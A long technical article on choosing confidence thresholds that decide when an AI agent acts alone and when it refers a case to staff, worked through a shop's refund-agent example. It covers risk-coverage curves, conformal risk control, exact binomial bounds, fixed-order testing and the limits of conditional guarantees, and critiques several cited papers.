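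If the curve were flat, the score would be useless, because the agent would be wrong 15% of the time however few refunds it executed. The curve depends on both the score and the model. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two confidence scores for the same image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. When the classifier answered on 60% of the photographs, its error rate was 10% with one score and over 20% with the other.

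### Choosing a point by cost or by error rate

The oldest rule for choosing when to act starts from costs. C. K. Chow developed it in papers on recognition systems in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong action costs w, a referral costs r, and the proposed action is right with probability p. Acting then costs (1 − p) × w on average, so the agent should act only when this is at most r:

p ≥ 1 − r/w

If a wrong refund costs the shop €40 and a review costs €4, the agent should execute refunds that are at least 90% likely to be right. Thresholds A and B create three groups, and only the top one is accurate enough, at 97.5%, so the shop would choose B. The error rate of executed refunds would then be 2.5%. This is well below the cost ratio of 10% because that ratio limits the chance of error only for the least certain refund executed, and the others are more likely to be right.

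Chow's rule needs the probability for each action and a price for each kind of mistake. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that anyone can set meaningful prices in many applications, and give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, instead described the problem as a trade-off between risk and coverage, and adopted the name "selective classification" for it. An operator can then fix the error rate and ask for the highest action rate that respects it:

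maximise the action rate, subject to executed error rate ≤ α

In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) also describe the reverse problem of minimising the error rate at a fixed action rate. This would suit a shop whose staff can review only a limited number of requests a day. The researchers tested 18 methods for this problem on 44 datasets and found no clear winner, so the shop would have to compare candidate scores on its own refunds.

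### Why a stricter threshold can raise the error rate

Raising the threshold never increases the joint error rate, because a stricter gate executes no new errors. But the executed error rate can rise, because the number of executed actions also falls. Suppose the gate executes k actions, of which e are wrong, and a stricter threshold removes j of them, of which d are wrong. The new rate, (e − d)/(k − j), is lower than e/k only if d/j is greater than e/k, meaning that the removed actions were wrong more often than the original k actions overall.

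Raising the threshold from A to B passes this test, since 19.5% of the refunds it removes are wrong, compared with 8.2% of all refunds executed under A. But suppose that 8 of the 10 errors above threshold B are among the 50 highest-scoring proposals, perhaps because some fraudsters write very convincing requests. A threshold that let through only those 50 would give an executed error rate of 16%, more than six times the rate under B.

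Raising the threshold can lower accuracy on real data. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that average accuracy rose with the threshold on all five of their datasets. But on one of them, a hair-colour recognition task, accuracy fell in the group that the model already handled worst, because its more confident answers there were more often wrong. They also proved that accuracy moves in only one direction as the threshold rises if the distribution of confidence, counted as negative for wrong answers, is symmetric and meets a condition on its shape. An operator has no particular reason to expect the distribution to have either property.

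The left end of the curve is also the noisiest part. At an action rate of 2%, the shop's curve would be computed from 20 proposals, so a single error would move it by five percentage points. For this reason, *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, ignores any threshold that accepts fewer than 30 answers. In an example from Traub and colleagues, an image classifier made 446 errors, but four confident ones caused the first four peaks in its curve. The four images were ambiguous or mislabeled. The shop should have someone recheck the errors with the highest confidence scores before concluding that it can't reach a strict target.

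### One number for the whole curve

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret the AURC as the expected error rate if someone picked the action rate uniformly at random. The shop would not pick its action rate at random, and with a 5% target it does not need to know the error rate at an action rate of 80%.

The AURC also mixes the quality of the score with the quality of the agent. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out, a model with many errors has a high AURC even if its score separates right from wrong perfectly. For a perfect ranking and a base error rate μ, meaning the error rate without a gate, the area is

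μ + (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ)

Suppose an agent is wrong half the time, but its confidence score ranks every correct action above every wrong one. Its area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.153, slightly worse than the 0.150 of an agent that is wrong 15% of the time and whose score is unrelated to correctness. Yet the first agent can take half of its actions without error, while the second can't meet a 5% error target however few actions it takes.

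The AURC gives the most weight to confident errors. An error at position u, measured as a fraction of the list from the top, adds to the executed error rate at every action rate c from u upwards, in proportion to 1/c. Summing over these action rates gives the error a weight of ln(1/u), in line with the formula in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025). An error one hundredth of the way down the list counts 6.6 times as much as an error in the middle, so a few wrong labels near the top can decide which score looks best. Traub and colleagues propose using the area under the joint error rate instead, which reduces that ratio to about two. On five of their six image datasets, this changed which of 13 confidence scores ranked in the top three.

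Their measure still averages over every threshold, though they suggest restricting it to the relevant part of the curve when an application rules out the rest. An operator with a fixed target can more simply compare scores by the action rate at that target, as *Adapt or Calibrate?* and *When should we trust the annotation?* both do. Phillips and colleagues also run a useful check, setting thresholds for a range of targets and measuring how far the error rate on test cases differs from each target.

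### The minimum share of referrals

The operator can calculate a limit on the action rate before choosing any score. Let μ be the base error rate, α the target for the executed error rate and p the action rate. If the gate meets the target, executed errors make up at most αp of all proposals. Referred errors make up at most 1 − p, since there cannot be more errors among the referred proposals than there are referred proposals. Together these must account for all the errors:

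μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

Rearranging gives the minimum share of referrals when μ exceeds α:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

For the refund agent this is 0.10/0.95, or 10.5%, so the shop must refer at least 106 of the 1,000 proposals. It might seem enough to refer 100 wrong ones and leave 50, but 50 errors among 900 executed refunds is 5.6%. (It would be enough for a joint error rate of 5%, for which the minimum is simply μ − α.)

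Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves a slightly more general version in which the loss on any one case is at most M. M replaces the 1 in the denominator, and the minimum rises when M is below 1 because each referral can remove less loss. Kotte also accounts for uncertainty in the base error rate. With 1,000 labelled cases and 95% confidence, this correction lowers the shop's minimum from 10.5% to about 6.5%.

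The 10.5% minimum is very optimistic, because the shop can reach it only if every refund it refers is wrong. That requires a score that places only wrong refunds at the bottom of the list. With a score that separated all the wrong proposals from the correct ones, the shop could reach zero errors by referring only 15% of proposals.

### What an imperfect ranking costs

Real gates also refer proposals that are right. Let q be the share of referred proposals that are wrong. If the executed error rate is exactly α, the share of referrals is

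(μ − α)/(q − α)

A perfect ranking has q = 1, which gives the minimum again. If the ranking is useless, q = μ and the formula gives 100%, so the agent would refer every proposal. With the evenly spaced errors assumed earlier, the refund agent refers about 531 proposals to meet the 5% target. Only 127 of them (24%) are wrong, so staff would also check about 404 correct refunds because the score doesn't separate them from wrong ones. If the score improved until half of the referred refunds were wrong, the shop would need to refer only 22% of proposals.

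With Alves and Vermeersch's trained score, 19% of all answers were wrong, as were 43% of the answers referred. For a 5% target error rate, the formula gives a referral rate of about 37%, close to the 37.9% they measured. If the score had ranked every wrong answer below every correct one, referring about 15% would have been enough.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analyse why real curves fall short of the perfect one. They distinguish five causes: sampling noise, changes in the data, a model that is too weak for the task, a score that orders the cases badly, and outcomes that nobody could predict from the available information. The last two need different remedies. If the refund agent can't see whether the warehouse has received a parcel, a better scorer using the same records may not help much, but access to the warehouse scans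 might.

In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, averaging five separately trained networks brought the curve closest to the ideal, while rescaling the confidence scores barely changed it. The paper suggests checking whether a score could be better by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. If the second model predicts them better than the existing score does, the ranking has room to improve.

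### How often a target could be certified

Kotte tested how often an operator could prove that a gate meets its target. The experiment covered six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets of structured text tasks, such as extracting names, filling in JSON fields and answering questions. With up to six confidence scores per task and targets of 5, 10, 15 and 20%, there were 716 configurations. For each one, Kotte used 60% of the cases to look for a threshold at which an upper confidence bound on the executed error rate was at or below the target, allowing a 10% chance (δ) that the bound fails, and kept the other 40% for testing.

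Few configurations passed. The Hoeffding bound, which ignores how much the losses vary, certified 51 (7.1%). The empirical Bernstein bound, which accounts for their variance, certified 72 (10.1%), and a method based on sequential betting certified 80 (11.2%). Each larger set contained the smaller ones, so 636 configurations failed under all three methods. No certified gate exceeded its target error rate on the test cases.

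Kotte explains the failures by the base error rate. The table gives averages over models, with graded losses for names and fields.

| Task | Base error rate | Minimum referrals at α = 10% | Best AUROC of any score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON fields | 3.3% | 0% | 0.82 |
| Exam questions, humanities | 33.3% | 25.9% | 0.67 |
| Names in news | 35.6% | 28.4% | 0.71 |
| Trivia questions | 44.1% | 37.9% | 0.82 |
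| Names in social media | 48.0% | 42.2% | 0.65 |
| Exam questions, science | 51.6% | 46.2% | 0.60 |
| Names in Wikipedia | 54.0% | 48.9% | 0.72 |
| Search-engine questions | 80.4% | 78.2% | 0.81 |

Only the JSON task had an average error rate below 10%, and on that task the gates could usually let everything through. The betting method certified 72 of the 88 configurations whose losses varied little, as happens when errors are rare, and 8 of the other 628.

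The base error rate can't be the whole explanation, because on the trivia questions a perfect ranking would have let the models answer 62% of the time with at most 10% errors. When the base error rate is above the target, the gate depends on its ranking, and most of the rankings were poor. Outside the JSON task, the two scores based on token probabilities had average AUROCs between 0.485 and 0.616, which gives a nearly flat curve. Kotte writes that neither the bound nor the score sets the difficulty, but in the paper's own analysis, for right-or-wrong losses, any referrals beyond the minimum come from imperfect ordering by the score.

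Kotte's single-author preprint tested text outputs, not agent actions. Its models are small or old by current standards, and stronger ones would make fewer errors on these tasks. The 11% depends on Kotte's mix of tasks, scores and targets, so it is not an estimate of how often an operator would succeed. The arithmetic of the minimum also applies to agents, provided that μ is the error rate on the cases the agent will meet. Most of Kotte's thresholds missed their targets when applied to a different, harder dataset.

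### What can rescue an unreachable target

Changing the threshold only selects a different point on the curve of error rate against the share of actions the agent takes. If the error rate is above the target at every threshold, or falls below it only where the agent does too little to be worth running, the operator has to change the agent, the confidence score or the target.

A better agent lowers the curve. If the shop could halve the refund agent's errors at every score level, threshold A would have an executed error rate of 4.1%, which meets the 5% target. The shop could then let through about 67% of requests instead of 47%. In Kotte's experiment, the average base error rate of the Qwen2.5 models fell from 49% to 36% as they grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter version was wrong on 24% of names in news, and Kotte could certify it at a 25% target but not at 10%.

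A better score can help as much without any change to the agent, as it did in Alves and Vermeersch's comparison. But the improvement has to be substantial. When Kotte combined several scores into one, the AUROC rose by only 0.004 on average, and the configurations that had failed with each of the individual scores still failed.

A better statistical method for setting the threshold can help only when the true curve meets the target but there are too few labelled cases for a cruder method to prove it. This is probably true of the 29 configurations that the betting method certified and the Hoeffding bound did not.

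## Setting the threshold on labelled data

Measuring the error rate on the same cases used to choose the threshold gives a figure that is too optimistic. The shop could compute the executed error rate at every candidate threshold and pick the loosest one that meets the target. With evenly spaced errors, as before, it would then automate 47% of requests, but the 5% error rate it observed on those cases would be too low.

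At the threshold where the true executed error rate is exactly 5%, the observed rate in a random sample will be at or below 5% about half the time. Whenever it is, the search picks that threshold or a looser one. If looser thresholds have higher true error rates, roughly half of the shops that search this way will have a true error rate above 5%, although all of them will report 5% or less.

Comparing several scores makes it more likely that at least one will appear accurate enough by chance. Suppose there are ten candidate scores, each with a threshold at which the agent executes 400 refunds in the sample, and the true error rate is 7% for each. Each score then has about a 7% chance of showing an error rate of 5% or less in the sample. If the ten results were independent, the chance that at least one score would show 5% or less would be about one half.

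A team with plenty of labelled cases can choose the threshold on one set and test it on another. With fewer cases, it needs a procedure that accounts for trying several thresholds on the same data.

### Split conformal prediction

The simplest such procedure comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. It gives each new case a set of possible answers and guarantees the set's coverage, meaning the probability that it contains the right answer. Suppose the refund agent chooses between a full refund, a partial refund, store credit and refusal, and gives each a probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. With scores turned round so that higher means more confident, it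 has three steps:

1. For each of the n labelled cases, take the probability that the agent gave to the correct decision.
2. Sort these numbers and find the k-th lowest, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Call it q.
3. For a new case, put every decision with a probability of at least q into the set.

With 1,000 cases and α at 5%, k is 50. The set misses the correct decision only if the new case's number is below q, which makes it one of the 50 lowest of all 1,001 numbers. If the cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001, so the chance of a miss is 50/1,001, just under 5%. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

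The guarantee would hold even if the probabilities were random noise, but only because each set would then contain many randomly selected decisions.

An agent can use these sets to decide when to act alone, by acting only if its set contains a single decision and asking for help otherwise. KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots that plan with a language model, works this way. If the agent acts and is wrong, its set must have missed the correct decision, which happens in at most 5% of all cases. The guarantee therefore covers the joint error rate, meaning the share of all cases in which the agent acts wrongly. It requires a fixed list of options that includes the correct one, and an agent that writes code or emails has no such list.

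### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, removed the need for sets. Their method bounds the expected value of any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Counting 1 for an action that is both executed and wrong, and 0 otherwise, gives such a loss. Let E(t) be the number of labelled cases that are executed and wrong at threshold t. The operator takes the most permissive threshold for which

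(E(t) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next case as an error because its outcome is unknown. For the shop, 49 executed errors give 50/1,001, or 4.995%, and 50 would give 5.09%, so the rule permits at most 49, the number under threshold A. The rule therefore allows the shop to use A, or to loosen it slightly as long as no other wrong proposal is executed, even though 8.2% of the refunds executed under A are wrong.

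The proof compares the shop's threshold with t′, the most permissive threshold at which at most 5% of all 1,001 cases are executed errors. The shop could find t′ only if it already knew the new case's label. Its own threshold is at least as strict as t′, because it meets the target even with the new case counted as an error. A stricter threshold never adds executed errors, so the new case is no more likely to be one under the shop's threshold than under t′. At t′, at most 50 of the 1,001 cases are executed errors. Since t′ doesn't depend on the order of the cases, and each case is equally likely to be the new one, the chance that the new case is an executed error is at most 50 in 1,001, which is below 5%. The guarantee therefore holds even though the shop uses the labels to choose its threshold.

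The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it limits the error rate averaged over possible sets of labelled cases. For independent cases without tied scores, *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the expected loss is at most 2/(n + 1) below the target, which is 0.2 percentage points here. If a hundred shops each drew their own 1,000 cases, about 48 would get a threshold with a true joint error rate above 5%, and about eight would get one with a rate above 6%. The paper's experiments show a similar spread. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing at most 10% of the area of intestinal polyps, the miss rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

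*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models that sample several chains of reasoning and vote on the answer. The bounded quantity, which the paper calls the confident-error rate, is the probability that the system answers and is wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the target set at 10%, the system declined fewer than 5% of the problems and got 90.1% of the rest right, compared with 87.4% when it used the same weighted vote and answered everything. Because it answered nearly every problem, its joint and executed error rates are almost equal.

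### Testing the executed error rate

An operator who needs a bound on the executed error rate can use a standard statistical test. Suppose the shop fixed its threshold before it saw the labels, and the gate executes k of the labelled cases, e of them wrong. If the cases are independent, e has a binomial distribution with k trials and the true executed error rate as the probability. The exact upper bound, also known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the b that solves

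Σ C(k, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵏ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to e

The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors if the true rate were b. If the true rate were higher than b, a sample this good would occur with a probability below δ. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

b = e/k + √(ln(1/δ)/(2k))

For the refund agent, with α and δ both at 5% and each threshold considered alone:

| Procedure | Error rate it bounds | Threshold A (49 wrong of 600) | Threshold B (10 wrong of 400) |
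|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Joint, on average over calibration sets | 5.0%, passes | 1.1%, passes |
| Exact binomial bound | Joint, with 95% probability | 6.2%, fails | 1.7%, passes |
| Exact binomial bound | Executed, with 95% probability | 10%, fails | 4.2%, passes |
| Hoeffding's bound | Executed, with 95% probability | 13%, fails | 8.6%, fails |

Threshold A passes only the first test. Even for the joint error rate, a shop that wants 95% confidence in the threshold it uses can allow at most 38 executed errors in 1,000, instead of 49.

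Hoeffding's bound fails B because it adds the same margin, 6.1 percentage points for 400 cases, whether the observed error rate is 2.5% or 50%. Rare errors vary much less from sample to sample than common ones, and the exact bound takes this into account. Since any statistics package can compute the exact bound, an operator with right-or-wrong labels has no reason to use Hoeffding's. The exact bound is binomial, so it does not apply to graded losses, such as the overpaid share of a refund. Hoeffding's inequality or one of its refinements is still useful for those.

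### Testing many thresholds

The 4.2% bound holds if B was the only candidate. If the shop tests many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, each test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use binary search to limit the number of tests. Their algorithm tests a threshold in the middle of the ranking, moves to a looser one if it passes and a stricter one if it fails, and repeats this about log₂ n times, dividing δ equally among the tests. The shop would run ten tests at 0.5% each. At that level the exact bound for B is about 5.3%, so B would narrowly fail. Dividing δ loosens the bound less when there is more data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images and a δ of only 0.1%. With a 1% error target, their classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of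 those. Its error rate also stayed below the certified bound at the five other targets they tried.

The proof treats the tested thresholds as fixed, but the search chooses each one after looking at the labels. This is harmless if the true error rate only rises as the threshold loosens, but the error rate among executed actions can also fall.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general method. For each threshold on a list, the operator tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above α by computing a p-value, the probability of seeing so few errors if the rate were exactly α. A low p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe. The operator then applies a correction that keeps the chance of certifying even one unsafe threshold at or below δ.

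The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds. B has a p-value of 0.94%, so it would pass as one of five candidates, for which the limit is 1%, but fail as one of six.

Testing in a fixed order avoids this division. The operator lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the labels, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The operator can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ, however long the list is.

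The shop can therefore test B and then A, each at 5%. B passes and A fails, so the shop installs B. With a finer list of thresholds and evenly spaced errors, the tests would continue past B to about 420 executed refunds, 13 of them wrong. The shop could then automate 42% of requests with a guarantee, compared with 47% if it read the threshold off the curve, which gives no guarantee.

Testing can stop at the strict end of the list before it reaches a threshold that would pass. With α and δ at 5%, a threshold needs at least 59 executed cases to pass even if none is wrong, so if the first threshold on the list executes only 25 refunds, testing always stops there. *Learn then Test* drops thresholds with fewer than 25 accepted cases in its image experiment, but there it sets α at 15% and δ at 10%, for which 15 error-free cases are enough. Errors with high confidence scores can also stop testing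 early. If 8 of B's 10 errors were among the 50 highest-scoring refunds, a list that began near the top would certify nothing, even though B passes on its own. One remedy in *Learn then Test* is to start from several points on the list and divide δ among them. With two starting points, one of them at B, the shop would test from each at a δ of 2.5%, and B would still pass. The shop has to choose the starting points without looking at the labels, for instance by using older data.

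### How many labelled cases a target needs

If a gate makes no errors on k executed cases, the exact bound is at or below α when (1 − α)ᵏ ≤ δ, or

k ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a δ of 5%, this is roughly 3/α.

| Target for the executed error rate | Executed cases needed with no errors | With one error | With no errors, using Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 14,979 |
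| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 1.5 million |

These numbers count only executed cases, because referred cases do not enter the bound. At threshold B's action rate of 40%, the shop would have to run the agent on about 750 requests to get 299 above the threshold, but staff would need to label only those 299. For a target of 0.1%, which might suit irreversible payments, they would have to label 2,995 cases and find no errors. At two minutes a case, labelling would take about 100 hours, and a single error would increase the number of cases needed by more than half.

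The number of cases required also grows as the true error rate gets closer to the target. To certify an error rate of at most 5% when the observed rate is 4%, the shop would need about 1,350 executed cases.

Conformal risk control can start with much less data. If no errors were executed in the labelled data, 19 cases are enough for a 5% target and 999 for 0.1%. It needs fewer cases because it bounds only the joint error rate, and only on average over calibration sets. If a gate is reported to meet a 0.1% target after 1,000 labelled cases, an operator should suspect that the guarantee is of this kind.

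### CORA, a gate for agents that operate phones

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal risk control to agents that tap, type and swipe on a phone. A model called the Guardian estimates the risk of each proposed action, and one minus this risk can serve as the confidence score. If the score is too low, a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends asking the user to confirm, letting the agent reconsider, or aborting.

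Feng and colleagues choose the threshold with the formula (E(t) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where E(t) counts actions that are executed and harmful. The denominator includes actions that the gate stops, so the formula bounds the joint error rate. Yet they write that setting α to 1% ensures that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", which would be a bound on the executed error rate. If the gate let through half of all actions, the formula would allow up to 2% of executed actions to be harmful.

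In one test on 1,075 held-out steps, with α at 5%, the gate let through 89.95% of steps. The harm rate was 2.42% of all steps, which would be about 2.7% of the executed steps, both below the 5% limit.

The choice matters much more on Phone-Harm, a benchmark Feng and colleagues built with 150 tasks in which the agent can do harm and 150 harmless ones. The table compares CORA with an ungated AutoGLM, the phone agent CORA builds on.

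| | AutoGLM, harmful tasks | CORA, harmful tasks | AutoGLM, all tasks | CORA, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed and harmful, share of all steps | 3.58% | 4.37% | 1.79% | 2.19% |
| Harmful, share of executed steps | 6.42% | 5.34% | 2.48% | 2.44% |
| Action rate | 44.44% | 79.80% | 72.22% | 89.69% |

On the harmful tasks, CORA had a higher joint harm rate (the amount of harm per proposed step) than the ungated agent. But it carried out 80% of steps instead of 44%, and a smaller share of the executed steps was harmful. It was also better at choosing the right response to a harmful step, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 85%, compared with 40%. A user who wants the phone to get things done might well prefer CORA despite its higher joint harm rate.

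The paper calls the action rate the "Goal Achievement Rate", but its appendix defines it as the share of steps executed, so the 79.80% is not the share of goals the agent achieved. On 20 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, AndroidWorld, CORA completed eight and AutoGLM completed six, a difference too small to show an improvement.

The harm figures also do not quite match their definitions. The share of executed steps that are harmful should equal the joint rate divided by the action rate, which for AutoGLM would be 8.1% instead of the reported 6.42%. For GPT-5, Feng and colleagues report a lower harm rate among executed steps (0.34%) than among all steps (0.40%), which is impossible under the definitions in the appendix. They must have computed at least one of these quantities differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

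The 4.37% does not confirm the 5% guarantee either, because people wrote the Phone-Harm tasks separately from the calibration data, so the two are not exchangeable. CORA can also correct for shift by weighting the calibration cases to match the apps in use. In a separate test of the Diagnostician, the harm rate at the calibrated threshold was 5.67%, above the target. Chance could explain the excess, which is only about one standard error. But the action rate was also higher than in the first test at the same threshold, 93.30% instead of 89.95%, so the Diagnostician probably let through some actions that the Guardian had stopped, and the formula does not cover those actions.

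### Bounding the executed error rate on average

Binomial tests bound the executed error rate with high probability, at a considerable cost in data. Several papers from 2026 look for a cheaper bound that holds on average, as conformal risk control does for the joint rate. They start by rewriting the target. The executed error rate is at most α when

E[executed × (wrong − α)] ≤ 0

where "executed" and "wrong" are 1 or 0. With α at 5%, each executed error adds 0.95 to the running total and each correct action subtracts 0.05. As the threshold loosens, the total can go up and down, so the proof of conformal risk control fails at the step where a stricter threshold is never worse. *Conformal Risk Control* itself includes an example in which a loss of this up-and-down kind ends up close to its maximum, whatever the target.

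An earlier method, Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC), uses the loosest threshold at which this total on the calibration set is −1 or lower. In the refund example, that threshold is only a few refunds stricter than the one read off the curve. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example with independent cases in which LEC misses its target.

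How far such a rule can miss depends on how much its threshold moves when one case is added or removed. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves that the expected total per case exceeds zero by at most

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1)

where K is the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold moves when one case is left out. K tends to be small when the score ranks errors well, because the error curve then crosses the target quickly. If the shop's threshold moved by five places on average, β would be 0.95 percentage points.

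Angelopoulos adds β directly to the permitted executed error rate. But the inequality above averages over all cases, including referred ones, so the excess among executed actions is β divided by the action rate, as Wang, Ye and colleagues point out. At an action rate of 47%, the 0.95 points become 2.0, and the shop could claim an executed error rate of at most 7%. The shop would also have to estimate E[K] by resampling its data, and that estimate has no general finite-sample guarantee.

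*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) studies the case where the operator chooses from a finite list of thresholds. The error rate can exceed the target by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of thresholds and shrinks as the calibration set grows. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so this excess cannot be eliminated without further assumptions.

To remove the excess, Wang, Ye and colleagues start from a threshold that is already safer than necessary, the "anchor", and loosen it by a limited number of places. The anchor's margin is its action rate times the gap between the target and its executed error rate. For threshold B this is 0.40 × (5% − 2.5%), or 1 percentage point. Even if the shop knew this margin exactly, the better of their two bounds would allow only seven refunds beyond B, about a third as many as fixed-order testing allows. In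 practice the shop would also need separate labelled data to establish the margin. Their experiments also show little room to loosen the threshold when the margin is small. For an operator with a few hundred executed cases, the fixed-order test therefore seems the better choice, and it also gives a guarantee for the threshold actually installed.

Bai and Jin use e-values instead of a threshold search. In their method, an e-value is a non-negative number V, computed from the calibration set and the new case's score, such that the expected product of the loss and V is at most 1. If the agent acts only when V is at least 1/α, then αV is at least 1 whenever it acts. The joint error rate, which is the expected loss from executed actions, is therefore at most α times the expected product of the loss and V, and so at most α.

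For the executed error rate, their method processes cases in batches and bounds the expected average loss among the actions executed in a batch, counting a batch with no actions as zero. With one request per batch, this is again the joint error rate, because the average is 1 for an executed error and 0 otherwise. With large batches, it comes close to the executed error rate. A shop could use this version if it decides its refunds in an overnight batch, but not if its agent answers customers one at a time.

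### Different guarantees under similar names

Papers use "conformal risk control" for different guarantees, so an operator can't tell from the name alone which one a gate has. In the original paper, it means a bound on an average loss, which is a bound on the joint error rate under the usual choice of loss for a gate. Kotte's study of language model outputs uses the name for high-probability tests of the executed error rate, which are much harder to pass. *CORA* uses the original formula but describes it in a way that fits the executed error rate.

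Papers also differ in their notation. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use 1 − α for the share of questions the model answers, so α is the share it refers. They argue, reasonably, that the probability of being right given that the model answered is more useful than a joint probability, since anyone can see whether it answered. But their bound on this probability includes the share of correct answers in the calibration set as a factor, and treats that share as the true probability. In the shop's data the share is 85%, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so a bound of this form would need an extra allowance to hold for finite samples.

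A failure chance can likewise apply to different events. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a check that an agent runs before using a software tool, to confirm that the tool behaves like the one it expects. Here δ bounds the chance that the check returns a wrong tool. The paper states that δ does not bound the error rate among the cases the check decides, which can be much higher than δ if the check rarely decides.

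Even when a paper states its theorem correctly, the theorem may not cover the procedure an operator would copy. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) bounds the executed error rate with high probability. Its theorem requires a list of K thresholds fixed in advance, each tested at δ/K. But the paper's algorithm tests every score in the calibration set as a threshold, each at the full δ, and keeps the loosest one that passes, without stopping at the first failure. With 1,000 refunds, that could mean 1,000 uncorrected tests. If the shop followed the theorem with a list of 100 thresholds, each would have to pass at 0.05%, and threshold B, with a p-value of 0.94%, would fail.

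## Guarantees for a single decision and for groups of decisions

With 10 errors among the 400 refunds executed at threshold B, the shop can be 95% confident that the executed error rate is at most 4.2%. Suppose 20 of those refunds were for large amounts, and 4 of the 20 were wrong.

| | Executed | Wrong | Error rate | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large refunds | 20 | 4 | 20% | 40% |
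| All other refunds | 380 | 6 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Total | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 4.2% |

The 4.2% bound is still correct, but it applies to the average over everything that B executes. If a group makes up a share p of executed actions and the overall error rate is α, the group's error rate can be as high as α/p. Large refunds are 5% of executed refunds, so at an overall error rate of 5%, every large refund could be wrong if the agent made no other mistakes.

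Even if the group of 20 large refunds had contained no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would still have been 14%, so the shop could not have concluded much from that either. The four errors it did contain are probably not due to chance, though. If the ten errors were distributed at random, a group of 20 chosen beforehand would contain four or more of them less than once in 1,000 times. But an analyst who compared a thousand possible groups could easily find one this bad by chance, and would need new labelled cases to confirm the pattern.

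A marginal guarantee holds on average over all cases, while a conditional guarantee holds within a group or for one exact situation. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) compared overall and within-group error rates on a standard set of emails, using split conformal prediction with a 5% error target. Over eight random splits of the data, the error rate averaged 5.75%, close to the target. But it was 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for those with many. It was 9.1% for spam and 3.6% for ordinary email.

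### Why nobody can check a single refund's error probability

The shop could divide its refunds into ever smaller groups until each contained a single request. The guarantee would then apply to the error probability of each decision.

No two requests have exactly the same wording, amount and customer history. The agent at one shop might have a 10% chance of error on every request, while the agent at another is certain to be wrong on one request in ten, with no pattern to which ones, and certain to be right on the rest. If no request occurs twice, the labelled data from the two shops look the same, with errors scattered at random through a tenth of the cases. The data therefore can't show whether a given request's error probability is 10%, as at the first shop, or either 0% or 100%, as at the second.

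More data of the same kind would not help, because each new case would also be a situation seen only once. Lee and Ren (2025) give the same explanation for continuous data in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*: past situations almost surely differ from the new one, so they carry no information about the spread of its outcomes. A model can still estimate a refund's error probability by treating similar requests alike, and the estimate may be good. But the analyst has to assume that similar requests have similar error probabilities, because the labels can't establish this.

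### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Vovk proved a general version of this. Suppose a procedure builds prediction sets from independent labelled cases, and its sets contain the right answer with probability at least 95% in every situation, whatever distribution the cases come from. Then in almost any situation that has no chance of recurring exactly, the set contains each possible answer, right or wrong, with probability at least 95%.

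The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, for some range of refund requests, the procedure leaves "store credit" out of the set more than 5% of the time. Some part of that range is so small that the calibration set almost certainly contains no case from it. If store credit were always the right answer in that part, the calibration data would almost certainly look the same, so the procedure would still leave out store credit more than 5% of the time, and it would be wrong each time. Vovk adapted this argument from Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, whose 2014 version concerns predictions of a number and shows that a procedure with such a guarantee must give intervals of infinite expected length.

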